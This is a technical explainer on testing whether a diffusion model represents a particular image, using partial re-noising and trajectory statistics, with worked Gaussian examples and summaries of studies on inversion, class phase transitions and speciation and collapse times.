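# Partial re-noising and trajectory statistics as tests of whether a diffusion model represents an image

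## What it means for a diffusion model to represent an image

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates images by removing noise. It trains on pictures with added Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve, independently for each pixel and colour channel) and learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and denoises it step by step.

A diffusion model represents a particular image if it would ever produce something like it. A good reconstruction of the image is weak evidence of this, for a mathematical reason, so two families of tests try to do better. The first adds some noise to the image, stopping short of pure noise, and then denoises it, as the editing method SDEdit does, to see whether the image returns. The second computes trajectory statistics, such as length or bending, from the path that carries the image to pure noise.

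### Adding and removing noise

Write a clean image as a long list of pixel values $x_0$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a list of the same length filled with standard Gaussian noise. At noise level $t$ the image becomes

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \varepsilon .$$

In the usual convention, $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$. As $t$ goes from 0 (clean) to its maximum $T$ (pure noise), $a_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 and $b_t$ rises from 0 to nearly 1. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ and returns an estimate of the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its trained weights.

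The noise estimate also gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of noised images, which is approximately $-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/b_t$. The score is the direction in which $x_t$ would have to move to become more probable, so a network that can predict noise has also learned this direction at every noise level.

Sampling uses the prediction to guess the clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - b_t\varepsilon_\theta)/a_t$, and then puts slightly less noise back:

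$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{b_{t-1}^2 - s^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta + s z .$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $s$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. When $s$ is above zero, the sampler is random, and the same starting noise leads to a different image each time. Setting $s = 0$ gives the DDIM sampler (from "denoising diffusion implicit models"), which is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the image.

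Dividing the deterministic step by $a_{t-1}$ shows what it is doing. With $y = x/a$ and $\sigma = b/a$, the step reads $y_{t-1} = y_t + (\sigma_{t-1} - \sigma_t)\,\varepsilon_\theta$, which is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, for the differential equation

$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma} = \varepsilon_\theta .$$

This is the probability-flow ODE. *SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the member of a family of sampling equations with no randomness. With an exact score, every member gives the same distribution of images at each noise level.

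An ODE can be run in either direction, and DDIM inversion runs this one from image to noise to find a starting noise that reproduces the image. The step from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ requires the network's prediction at $x_t$, but $x_t$ is not yet known, so DDIM inversion feeds the network $x_{t-1}$ instead. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) describes this approximation as often good enough for reconstruction but poor when there are few steps. Fixed-point methods correct it by substituting each new estimate of $x_t$ back into the equation until the estimate stops changing.

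Many large diffusion models also use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that expands it again. These latent diffusion models add and remove noise only in the compressed version. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, compresses a 1024 × 1024 colour image into a 4 × 128 × 128 array, which contains 48 times fewer numbers. Any detail the autoencoder cannot preserve is lost before the diffusion model runs, so part of any reconstruction error may come from the autoencoder.

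### Why a good reconstruction is weak evidence

If the network's output varies smoothly with its input, exactly one solution of the ODE passes through each point, so two paths can never cross or merge. Solving the equation exactly from an image to pure noise and then back therefore returns the same image. This applies equally to a photograph, an X-ray and television static, so each has a starting noise from which the model can reach it. It also depends little on training, since it would hold for a smooth network with random weights. In a latent model, the same is true of every compressed array, and hence of every image that the decoder can output.

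A one-pixel model shows that an image can be reachable but very improbable. Suppose the training data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The exact ODE then multiplies the starting noise by 0.1, so a starting noise of 10 produces the value 1, and the model reconstructs that value without error. But a standard Gaussian sample lands ten or more standard deviations from zero with probability of about $10^{-23}$, so in practice the model will never generate that value.

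Real models can accurately reconstruct images from domains they were not trained on. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a model trained only on dog faces, inverted 1,000 images from each of several other domains and reconstructed them. The mean absolute error was 0.073 for dogs, 0.073 for human faces, 0.074 for churches and 0.067 for galaxies, so the model reconstructed galaxies slightly more accurately than dogs. Yet they note that it generates dogs from fresh Gaussian noise. They also denoised the starting noise of a human face while gradually increasing the sampler's randomness, and the face drifted toward a dog, so the accurate reconstruction depended on following the deterministic path closely. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) makes a related point about image restoration,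 using a model trained on celebrity faces in place of one trained on churches.

By contrast, a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator, turns a short code into an image in a single pass. The code is typically only a few hundred numbers long, so most images lie outside the GAN's range. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested what a GAN leaves out by trying to invert it, that is, to find an input that reproduces a given image. Inverting the whole generator proved too hard, so they inverted only its later layers, reasoning that these can produce anything the whole GAN can. The method recovered 100 of the GAN's own images almost perfectly. When they applied it to real photographs, large human figures and fences vanished from the reconstructions of church scenes, and a bedroom model turned a dining table with a white cloth into something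 like a bed. Because the method worked on images known to lie within the GAN's range, the missing objects can be attributed to the GAN rather than to the inversion method.

A failed reconstruction does not show that a diffusion model is unable to generate an image, because practical inversion can fail even on images that the model has just made. The clearest case is text-to-image models, which normally run the network with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, $\varepsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + \omega\,[\varepsilon_\theta(\text{prompt}) - \varepsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]$, where $\omega$ is the guidance scale and $\varnothing$ the empty prompt. In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) generated 7,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 at $\omega = 7$, from 700 prompts and ten starting noises, and used a fixed-point method to invert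 each with the same prompt and guidance. They measured agreement by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which 40 decibels means a typical pixel error of 1% of the full range. The scores ranged from 6 to almost 70 decibels. For the prompt "a plant against a wall", one starting noise gave 8.6 decibels and another gave 64.5.

### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a diffusion model represents a photograph of a particular lighthouse at dusk might mean that the model sometimes generates pictures close to it. They might mean that the model has memorised the photograph from its training data and reproduces it nearly exactly. Or they might only mean that the model can generate a picture of a lighthouse at dusk when prompted for one.

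One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A model can draw excellent lighthouses but never put one on this headland under this sky. It can have memorised a photograph and reproduce it when given the original caption, but hardly ever otherwise. A picture of plain blue sky may have many near neighbours among the model's samples even though the model has copied nothing.

The claim about nearby samples is the one that "represented" will stand for. Call the distribution of images that the model generates from pure noise its prior, and write it $p(x \mid c)$ when the prompt is $c$. The image $x^*$ is represented if

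$$\Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,d(x, x^*) \le r\,\big] \ge \pi ,$$

that is, if samples fall within distance $r$ of it with some appreciable probability $\pi$. This wording is a convention, and none of the works named here defines the term so. Zhu and colleagues in fact use "representation ability" for the power to reconstruct arbitrary images, which is reachability.

The definition is meaningless without a stated distance. The chance of generating any one image exactly is almost zero, so a small enough $r$ makes every image unrepresented, while a large enough $r$ makes every image represented. The choice of distance also matters, since two photographs of the same scene shifted by a few pixels can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel. The prompt matters because it changes the prior. An image may be ordinary among samples for "a lighthouse at dusk" but extremely rare among samples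 for an empty prompt. The guidance scale also changes the distribution, so the definition should specify it too.

In principle, one could draw samples and count how many fall within $r$ of the image, but rare images require too many samples. If none of 10,000 samples falls within $r$, the true probability could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% upper bound). Finding an image that appears once in a million samples would take more samples than most studies can draw.

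### Inspecting the starting noise

Reconstruction might still be a useful test if we also examine the starting noise recovered by inversion. Perhaps this noise looks ordinary only for images the model represents, as in the one-pixel example. There is some evidence for this. When Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the noise codes of dog images from those of another domain, it was right 97% of the time on held-out human faces and 100% of the time on galaxies, although the distances and angles among the codes were almost the same in every domain. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) reports that the codes of inverted sketches differ visibly from a standard Gaussian, and that one of them still produces a sketch-like cat when the prompt asks for a photo.

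However, the codes recovered from images that the model itself generated also differ from true noise. Staniszewski and colleagues generated images from known noise, inverted them by DDIM, and measured how strongly neighbouring values in the recovered code correlate (the mean of the 20 largest correlations within small patches). True noise scores about 0.04 by chance. The recovered codes scored 0.155 for SDXL and 0.498 for DeepFloyd IF, a model that works directly on pixels, but only 0.045 for a latent model of faces. They traced the correlation to the first inversion steps, where the approximation is worst in smooth regions such as sky. Replacing the first 4% of steps with ordinary random noising removed most of the correlation and slightly reduced fidelity.

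Even a near-perfect reconstruction guarantees little about the code. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2025) introduce a self-interpolation test. They generate an image from a known starting noise, then invert the image to predict that noise. Next, they generate an image from the point halfway between the true and predicted noise, interpolating along an arc rather than a straight line to keep the noise vector's length plausible. If the prediction is good, this should produce the same image. The table gives mean squared errors for plain DDIM inversion, the fixed-point method ReNoise, and their own hybrid, which solves the first step by gradient descent.

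| Method | Reconstruction, faces | Midpoint, faces | Midpoint, bedrooms | Midpoint, churches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.029 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ReNoise | 0.00002 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Hybrid | 0.00002 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

On faces, ReNoise reconstructs more than a thousand times more accurately than DDIM inversion, but its interpolation midpoints are far worse. The predicted noise had a mean squared error of 0.88, where two unrelated noise samples would differ by 2. The authors conclude that fixed-point methods interpolate worse in general, but their results support this only for faces, and the order reverses for bedrooms and churches. Both existing methods often gave corrupted midpoints across the datasets. The study covers unconditional pixel-space models, so it does not show how large the effect is in a prompted latent model.

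The model under test generated every picture in that experiment from genuine Gaussian noise. Much of the strangeness in the codes therefore comes from the inversion method, so a strange code is a poor sign that an image is absent from the prior. Min and colleagues trace one cause to the score, which grows without limit as the noise level approaches zero if natural images occupy only a thin region of pixel space. This amplifies tiny errors near the clean image. Their remedy is to add a little noise before inverting. Different draws of that noise gave starting codes that were nearly at right angles to each other yet reconstructed almost the same picture. The reconstructions differ slightly, so this does not contradict the uniqueness of ODE paths, but it does mean that an image has no single starting noise to the accuracy anyone can see.

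### Measures for comparing images and detectors

The tests therefore need some other quantity to score, and the results mostly use two kinds of measurement. The first is a distance between images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained for vision tasks, compares the internal features at several layers and adds up the weighted differences. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images are less alike. LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts than a pixel-by-pixel error, but it misses differences that the network fails to detect. For a sense of scale, the DDIM reconstructions of Min and colleagues scored 0.606 with standard inversion and 0.135 with their added noise, using the same model and the same 300 bedroom photographs.

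The second is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which researchers usually use to grade out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. An OOD detector gives each image a score, which is used to decide whether the image comes from a different distribution than some stated reference, such as the model's training set. AUROC is the probability that the detector correctly ranks a random pair of images, one in-distribution and one OOD. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to rank pairs in the wrong order.

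AUROC does not determine what cut-off to use for a single image. If a detector flags 90% of OOD images and 10% of ordinary ones, then among 1,000 images of which 10 are OOD, it will flag 9 correctly and 99 by mistake. AUROC also depends heavily on which two classes the researchers chose, since dogs are easier to tell apart from galaxies than one dog breed is from another.

"OOD" and "unrepresented" also mean different things. Whether an image is OOD is usually judged against the training data, but a model can fail to represent images like those it was trained on, and it can represent images unlike them. Bau and colleagues studied church photographs with people in them, taken from the same collection as the GAN's training images. The photographs were in distribution by any ordinary standard, yet the generator left the people out.

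## Noising an image partway and denoising it

Inversion stores everything about an image in the starting noise, so the model can reconstruct nearly any image. Partial re-noising instead destroys some of the image, and the model has to fill in what was erased. Suppose the noise almost completely hides a lamp in the corner of a photograph, and the denoised picture has the same lamp in the same place. Then the model must have supplied most of the lamp. But if the noise was too weak to hide the lamp, its reappearance shows only that the denoiser works. The test therefore depends on how much noise it takes to erase a feature.

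### The procedure

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) credits the basic procedure to the 2020 paper on denoising diffusion by Ho, Jain and Abbeel. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) applied it to image editing, starting with a rough guide, such as a painting in a few coarse strokes, adding enough noise to cover its unnatural details, and denoising it into a realistic picture with the same composition. *U-Turn Diffusion* (2023) uses the procedure to make new images from real ones without running the whole noising process.

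To use it as a test on an image $x^*$:

1. Choose several noise levels between 0 and $T$.
2. At each level $t$, draw $n$ independent noises $\varepsilon_i$ and form $a_t x^* + b_t \varepsilon_i$.
3. Denoise each of these from level $t$ down to 0, which gives outputs $y_{t,i}$.
4. Measure the similarity of each output to $x^*$.
5. Average the similarities at each level and plot the averages against $t$.

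The plot is the return curve,

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}\big(x^*,\, y_{t,i}\big).$$

For every image, the curve starts at perfect similarity, because no noise has been added at $t = 0$. At $t = T$ the noise has replaced the image, so the output is an ordinary sample from the prior, and the curve ends at the typical similarity between $x^*$ and such samples. The test can add information only through how the similarity falls between these two points.

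Step numbers are a poor way to describe the noise levels, because different schedules add noise at different speeds. The noise variance $b^2$ is better. In the linear schedule that Meng and colleagues give for one of their two types of model, a fraction $\tau$ of the way through the noising,

$$b^2 = 1 - \exp(-0.1\tau - 9.95\tau^2).$$

$b^2$ is 0.10 a tenth of the way through the noising steps and 0.92 halfway through. Spacing the noise levels evenly by step number therefore puts half of them above 0.92, where little of the image is left.

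Each noise level needs several draws because one noised image can lead to quite different outputs. If an image keeps its class (dog, say, or church) in half of all draws, then 16 draws estimate that proportion with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and 100 draws with a standard error of 5. Even large images need several draws, because the changes within a single draw are correlated and don't average out. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) found that these changes come in blocks, which are largest near the noise level where the class changes. Its synthetic experiments used 256 draws for each of 256 starting points. Using the same noises for two images can reduce the number of draws needed to compare them.

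The denoising can be random or deterministic. SDEdit denoises randomly, adding fresh noise at every step. With an exact score and very small steps, this draws a clean image from $p(x_0 \mid x_t)$, the distribution of clean images that could have produced the noised one. Deterministic denoising follows the probability-flow ODE from the noised image, so all the variation between outputs comes from the noise added at the start. It also preserves more of the original's oddities, as the Gaussian example below shows.

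A prompt can restore content that the noise removed. Given the caption "a lighthouse at dusk", a good model draws a lighthouse even from pure noise, so a lighthouse in the output is no evidence about whether the model represents the original image. Guidance causes a further problem, which the Gaussian example also shows.

A latent model adds noise to the compressed array. Each latent value summarises a patch of the image, so the same $b^2$ may not hide the same features there as it does in pixels. It also makes sense to compare the outputs with an encoded and decoded copy of the image, so that information lost by the autoencoder does not count as drift. Meng and colleagues worked with pixels throughout.

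The test computes the similarity for each output and then averages the scores, because averaging the outputs first would produce a blurred image that the model would never generate. That image can be closer to the original than any of the outputs are.

### SDEdit's trade-off and its distance bound

Meng and colleagues wanted outputs that looked real and stayed close to the guide, but found a trade-off between the two. They made artificial stroke paintings by smoothing photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scene images, and reducing them to six colours. They varied the starting level $t_0$, expressed as a fraction of the noising time. They measured realism with the kernel inception distance, a statistical comparison between the outputs and real photographs (lower is better), and faithfulness with the squared pixel distance from the guide. As $t_0$ rose, the outputs became more realistic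 and less faithful.

SDEdit recommends values of $t_0$ from 0.3 to 0.6 for reasonable guides. A plain white guide needs more noise, since even the closest realistic image is far from it. On the linear schedule, 0.3 and 0.6 correspond to noise variances of 0.60 and 0.97. The painting's composition survives even at these noise levels, which makes the method useful for editing. Using it as a test calls for caution, because the layout of a flat painting in six colours comes back even though the model would hardly ever generate such a painting.

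One of their side experiments suggests that distance at a single noise level is a poor measure of how unnatural an input is. They gave a model trained on church images guides with 3 to 50 colours. The outputs from 3-colour guides were less realistic than those from 50-colour guides (0.0233 against 0.0126), but they were about equally far from their guides (36.0 against 37.4).

The paper also has a proposition that limits how far the output can be from the guide. It uses the convention in which noising leaves the image at full strength and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the squared length of the estimated score never exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

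$$\|x^* - y\|^2 \le \sigma^2\Big(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)\Big),$$

where $y$ is the output and $d$ is the number of pixel values. The first term comes from the score and the others come from random noise.

The printed proof has two gaps. It measures the distance from the noised guide rather than from the guide itself, and it adds the squares of two contributions without their cross term. Both are easy to repair by adding lengths instead of squares. The added noise moves the image, the score moves it again, and the sampler's own noise moves it a third time. The total distance is at most the sum of the three, so with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

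$$\|x^* - y\| \le \sqrt{C}\,\sigma^2 + 2\sigma\sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)} .$$

The conclusion also holds without the bound $C$, which matters because the true score can grow without limit near the clean image. The score is the noise prediction divided by the noise level, so if the noise prediction never exceeds a length $E$, the score can move the image by at most $2E\sigma$. Noise predictions usually have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, like real Gaussian noise. If they never exceed this length, the typical change per pixel value is at most about $4\sigma$. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.01$, that is 4% of the range.

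This argument doesn't depend on the training data or the prior, so it applies to any image, as exact inversion does. Denoising recovers every image if the added noise is low enough, so recovering an image at that noise level is not evidence that the model represents it.

### A Gaussian example

The bound is an upper limit, so it leaves open how much of an image actually returns. A one-pixel model with a Gaussian prior gives an exact answer. Let the prior have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and return to the convention in which $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Given a noised value $x_t$, the expected clean value is

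$$m + \frac{a s^2}{a^2 s^2 + b^2}\,(x_t - a m).$$

Substituting $x_t = a x^* + b\varepsilon$ and averaging over the noise gives

$$m + K(x^* - m), \qquad K = \frac{a^2 s^2}{a^2 s^2 + b^2} .$$

Random denoising thus preserves, on average, a fraction $K$ of the image's deviation from the prior mean. In deterministic denoising, the ODE has to rescale the noised distribution from a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a^2 s^2 + b^2}$ to $s$. It therefore multiplies every deviation by $s/\sqrt{a^2 s^2 + b^2}$. The fraction of the image's original deviation that survives is $\sqrt{K}$, which is larger than $K$ because $K$ is below 1.

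When $s^2 = 0.25$, a noise variance of 0.01 gives $K = 0.96$ and $\sqrt{K} = 0.98$, so nearly all of the image's deviation survives. A noise variance of 0.5 gives $K = 0.20$ and $\sqrt{K} = 0.45$. At this noise level, two people testing the same image could report that 20% or 45% of its deviation survived, only because they chose different samplers.

$K$ does not depend on $x^*$. At the lower noise level, a value one standard deviation from the mean and a value ten standard deviations from it both keep 96% of their deviation, although the prior almost never produces the second. Any score based only on the fraction preserved therefore cannot distinguish the two values.

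However, the absolute drift differs. At a noise variance of 0.01, the ordinary value moves by about 0.02 on average and the extreme value by 0.19. Single outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.14, so one draw would not reliably separate the two, but the average of 16 draws usually would. Absolute drift therefore still provides some information, provided that it is compared with the drift of ordinary images.

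In the same model, suppose the prior is centred on 0 with an empty prompt and on $m$ with the caption, with variance $s^2$ in both cases. Inserting the two noise predictions into the guidance formula gives exactly the prediction for a Gaussian centred on $\omega m$, where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. At $\omega = 7$, an image at the caption's mean $m$ drifts toward $7m$, and at a noise variance of 0.5 it moves by $4.8m$ on average. Strong guidance can therefore make an image that is typical of its caption look poorly represented. Real priors are not Gaussian, so the size of the effect will differ, but it seems prudent to run the test at $\omega = 1$ unless the claim is about the guided distribution.

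### When an image does not return

The Gaussian prior has no gaps, and at low noise it pulls every image only weakly toward the middle. A prior with two narrow clusters behaves differently. For example, half of the probability could lie near $+1$ and half near $-1$, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each cluster. An input of 0.3 would then be closer to the middle of the whole distribution than any typical sample, yet the model would practically never generate it.

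At a noise variance of 0.01, random denoising sends the input to about 0.97 in more than 99% of draws and to the cluster at $-1$ in the rest. Deterministic denoising sends it to about 0.86, also much nearer to the cluster at $+1$ than to the original input. A typical sample at $+1$ with the same noise ends up within a few hundredths of where it started. The test therefore clearly separates the two inputs at a noise level where the broad Gaussian returned almost everything.

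The contrast fades with more noise. At a variance of 0.5, the input at 0.3 goes to the positive cluster in 59% of draws and the negative one in 41%. The average of these outputs is 0.18, which is closer to 0.3 than any single output is, so averaging images before comparing them can make the model seem to reproduce the input better than it does. The typical sample at $+1$ returns to its own cluster in only 78% of draws, but the other 22% do not show that the model cannot produce it.

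The test also fails with too little noise. At a variance of 0.00004, the noise is small compared with the width of a cluster, and the input at 0.3 is denoised to about 0.36. If the clusters were infinitely narrow, the input would never return close to its starting point, but clusters in a real prior have some width. Useful noise levels exceed the width of a cluster but stay well below the distance between clusters.

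Natural images seem to resemble both examples. They occupy a thin region of pixel space, so brush strokes or static lie in a gap, and moderate noise removes them. But an image can also be rare without being separated from common images by a gap, like a face with an unusually long nose. Re-noising is much better suited to detecting the first kind of departure than the second.

There is an exact statement behind the idea that a re-noised image drifts toward what the model usually generates. Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, consider repeated re-noising with random denoising. Let $P(x)$ be the prior and $U_t(x \to x')$ the rate at which one pass at level $t$ turns image $x$ into image $x'$. For an exact model they prove that

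$$P(x)\,U_t(x \to x') = P(x')\,U_t(x' \to x).$$

If $x'$ is a million times as probable as $x$, then the pass is a million times as likely to turn $x$ into $x'$ as to turn $x'$ into $x$. However, this fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, and both may be tiny. An improbable image can remain largely unchanged at low noise because no small change would make it more probable.

Noising and then denoising therefore also leaves the prior as a whole unchanged. A sample from the model may turn into a different picture, but the new picture is still a fair sample from the model. The model's own samples can thus be used to measure how much change is normal at each noise level.

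Repeating the pass many times makes small drifts visible. In the Gaussian example, one random pass at a noise variance of 0.01 leaves 96% of the original deviation, and 100 passes leave only 2%. Meng and colleagues found that one to three repeats worked reasonably well for editing, and that more repeats gave more realistic pictures but took more computation. Real models are not exact, however, so after many passes, drift may reflect the model's errors as much as its prior. Kang and colleagues ran long chains with a language model that denoises masked text, and the text eventually turned to nonsense. They warn that approximation errors can accumulate in other diffusion models too.

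### Where the class changes

Real images have structure at many scales, which is unlikely to all disappear at the same noise level. Sclocchi and colleagues measured this with a diffusion model that works directly on the pixels of 256 × 256 images and receives no class label. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the thousand classes, noised them to various points of a 1,000-step schedule, and denoised them stochastically. They then passed each original and its output through a separate image classifier (ConvNeXt) and compared the activations at each layer by cosine similarity, where 1 means the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The classifier's early layers respond to local features such as edges and textures, and its last layer determines the class.

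At low noise, only local features changed. Around the halfway point of the schedule, the similarity of the classifier's final layer dropped sharply, and the output usually belonged to a different class. The early layers changed smoothly throughout. At noise levels beyond the drop, they were the most similar layers, which reversed the order seen at low noise. In one example, a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. In another, a car turned into a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights. The same pattern appeared with three other classifiers.

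This goes against the natural guess that heavy noise leaves only the large-scale features intact, which is also what Ho, Jain and Abbeel reported from individual images. It also complicates the scoring, because a distance that gives weight to early layers can register a partial return when the subject of the picture has changed completely. The curves show the most common similarity at each noise level but not the spread among images, so a particular photograph may change class well before or after the halfway point.

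For the sharpness of the drop they offer an explanation based on an artificial language. A class symbol expands into $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and so on through many levels. The rules allow only a fraction $f$ of all possible groups of symbols, so the neighbours of a damaged symbol help to identify it. Let $p$ be the probability that an ideal denoiser gives to the correct symbols at one level. For a large alphabet, its probability for the correct symbol one level up is roughly

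$$p' = \frac{p^s}{p^s + f(1 - p^s)} .$$

With $s = 2$ and $f = 1/4$, the equation has a tipping point at $p = 1/3$ (0.29 for the 32-symbol alphabet they used). If the probability starts above this point, it rises toward certainty from level to level, and if it starts below, it falls to chance. With many levels, a slight increase in noise at the bottom can therefore destroy the class at the top. When $sf$ exceeds 1, the neighbours carry too little information to correct errors, and any noise destroys the class in a deep enough hierarchy.

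They also ran a control without hierarchy, using two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions. The class similarity again dropped, at about 60% of the schedule, but the other layers followed it and the curves did not cross. An abrupt change of class is therefore not specific to images. Local features do seem to survive past that change only when the data is composed of reusable parts, though a single control is weak evidence.

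Kang and colleagues repeated the re-noising 100 times on 20 ImageNet photographs, at steps 100, 400 and 800 out of 1,000 (noise variances of about 0.10, 0.80 and 0.998 on the linear schedule). At the lowest level, the early-layer features drifted quickly while the deep ones lasted much longer. At the highest level, the deep features vanished slightly faster than the early-layer ones. The experiment is small, but it agrees with the earlier one on which features are lost first. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that brings the earlier results together, also reports forward–backward experiments on text.

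### Speciation and collapse

The noise level at which the class changes can be predicted from the data. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) divides generation into three stages. In the first, the trajectory is almost pure noise. The second begins at the speciation time, when the trajectory's class is determined. The third begins at the collapse time, when the trajectory converges on a single training image if the model has overfitted its training set.

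In their convention $a = e^{-t}$ and $b^2 = 1 - e^{-2t}$, so time runs from the clean image toward noise. The speciation time $t_S$ is the solution of

$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. The equation marks the point at which that variation, shrunk by the factor $a$, is no larger than the noise. Applied to this direction alone, the $K$ of the Gaussian example would be slightly above one half.

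To check the prediction, they trained a model on two classes from each of several datasets. They ran the denoising from pure noise to time $t$, made two copies of the result, and finished denoising each with independent noise. They then used a classifier to check whether the copies ended in the same class. For an exact model, the copies agree exactly as often as a real image keeps its class when noised to level $t$ and denoised, because a partly denoised sample has the same relation to its final image as a noised image has to its original. The experiment therefore measures the same thing without re-noising a real image. The agreement between copies rose from 50% at high noise to 100% at low noise, and on all the datasets the rise came near the predicted time.

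| Dataset | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $t_S$ | Noise variance $b^2$ at $t_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7.66 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 16.72 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 2.05 | 0.98 |

The last column follows from the formula, since $b^2 = 1 - 1/\Lambda$ at the speciation time. The 0.92 for small ImageNet pictures matches the halfway point of the linear schedule, where Sclocchi and colleagues saw the class change. The match is partly luck, because they used a thousand classes at 256 × 256 pixels, whereas Biroli and colleagues used only pandas and seashores at 32 × 32. Between the two ImageNet rows, doubling the width and height quadruples $\Lambda$, because more pixels carry the same information about the class. This raises the threshold from 0.67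 to 0.92, so a threshold measured at one resolution can't be assumed to hold at another.

The collapse time $t_C$ comes from a comparison of volumes. Noising a finite training set surrounds each training image with a ball of noised versions. At low noise the balls are separate, so a noised training image still identifies its original, and a model that has learned the training set exactly will return it there. At higher noise the balls together cover the same region as the true distribution, and the original is lost among the others. For Gaussian clusters of variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ training images of dimension $d$, the result of Biroli and colleagues amounts to saying that the collapse comes when the ratio of noise variance to remaining signal reaches

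$$\frac{b^2}{a^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^{2/d} - 1}.$$

Because of the exponent $2/d$, lowering $t_C$ requires very large training sets. For clusters of variance 1 and 32 × 32 images with three colour channels, lowering it to 1 (a noise variance of 0.86) would take about $10^{97}$ training images.

Real models avoid this collapse because they learn a smoother score than the exact one. Biroli and colleagues could study the collapse in practice only with very small training sets, 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet, where it occurred close to the predicted time. Their results don't give a collapse time for a large commercial model, but they suggest that the return curve of a memorised training image should show it still coming back almost exactly at noise levels where other images of its class turn into something else. Whether memorised images in real models behave this way has to be measured.

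According to Biroli and colleagues, the criteria for both times apply to random and deterministic sampling, since they depend only on the distribution of noised images. Three follow-ups from 2026 examine how general the criteria are. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* finds the same three stages in models of discrete data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* finds that in models that generate two kinds of data together, the speciation time shifts with the strength of the coupling between them. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* shows that changing the noising process can move the speciation time without changing the criterion for collapse. The class threshold therefore depends on the model and its noising process as well as on the data.

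### Noise levels for detail, layout and class

If we treat an image as a sum of independent features with different variances, the Gaussian formula shows roughly which features the noise erases at each level. Broad patterns of light and dark vary a lot between images, while fine textures vary little. The table gives $K$, the fraction that survives random denoising, on the linear schedule. The largest variance is about that of the main direction in LSUN, and the other two are illustrative.

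| Fraction of schedule | $b^2$ | Fine detail, $s^2 = 0.01$ | Intermediate, $s^2 = 0.25$ | Broad layout, $s^2 = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 8% | 68% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.7% | 14% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 2% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 9% |

If a feature survives in the noised image, it will reappear after denoising whatever the model's prior is. A noise level is therefore informative about a feature only once that feature's entry in the table is small. The test has power because real features are not independent, so a good model can restore an erased feature from the parts that remain.

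A noise variance of around 0.1 is already enough to erase fine detail. If the exact grain of a wooden table returns after denoising from that level, the model must have inferred it from the rest of the picture or remembered it. An ordinary image that the model represents well will usually come back with a different but equally plausible grain, so the loss of exact detail is not evidence against representation. At a variance of 0.01 or below, even fine detail mostly survives the noise, so its return is little evidence that the model supplied it.

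Testing layout requires much more noise. At a variance of 0.6, the lower end of SDEdit's recommended range, the noised image still contains almost all of the broad arrangement, so a stroke painting keeps its composition. The position of smaller objects can be informative between that variance and the class threshold. The overall arrangement of light and dark becomes informative only at variances of about 0.97 and above, where the subject of the picture may well have changed.

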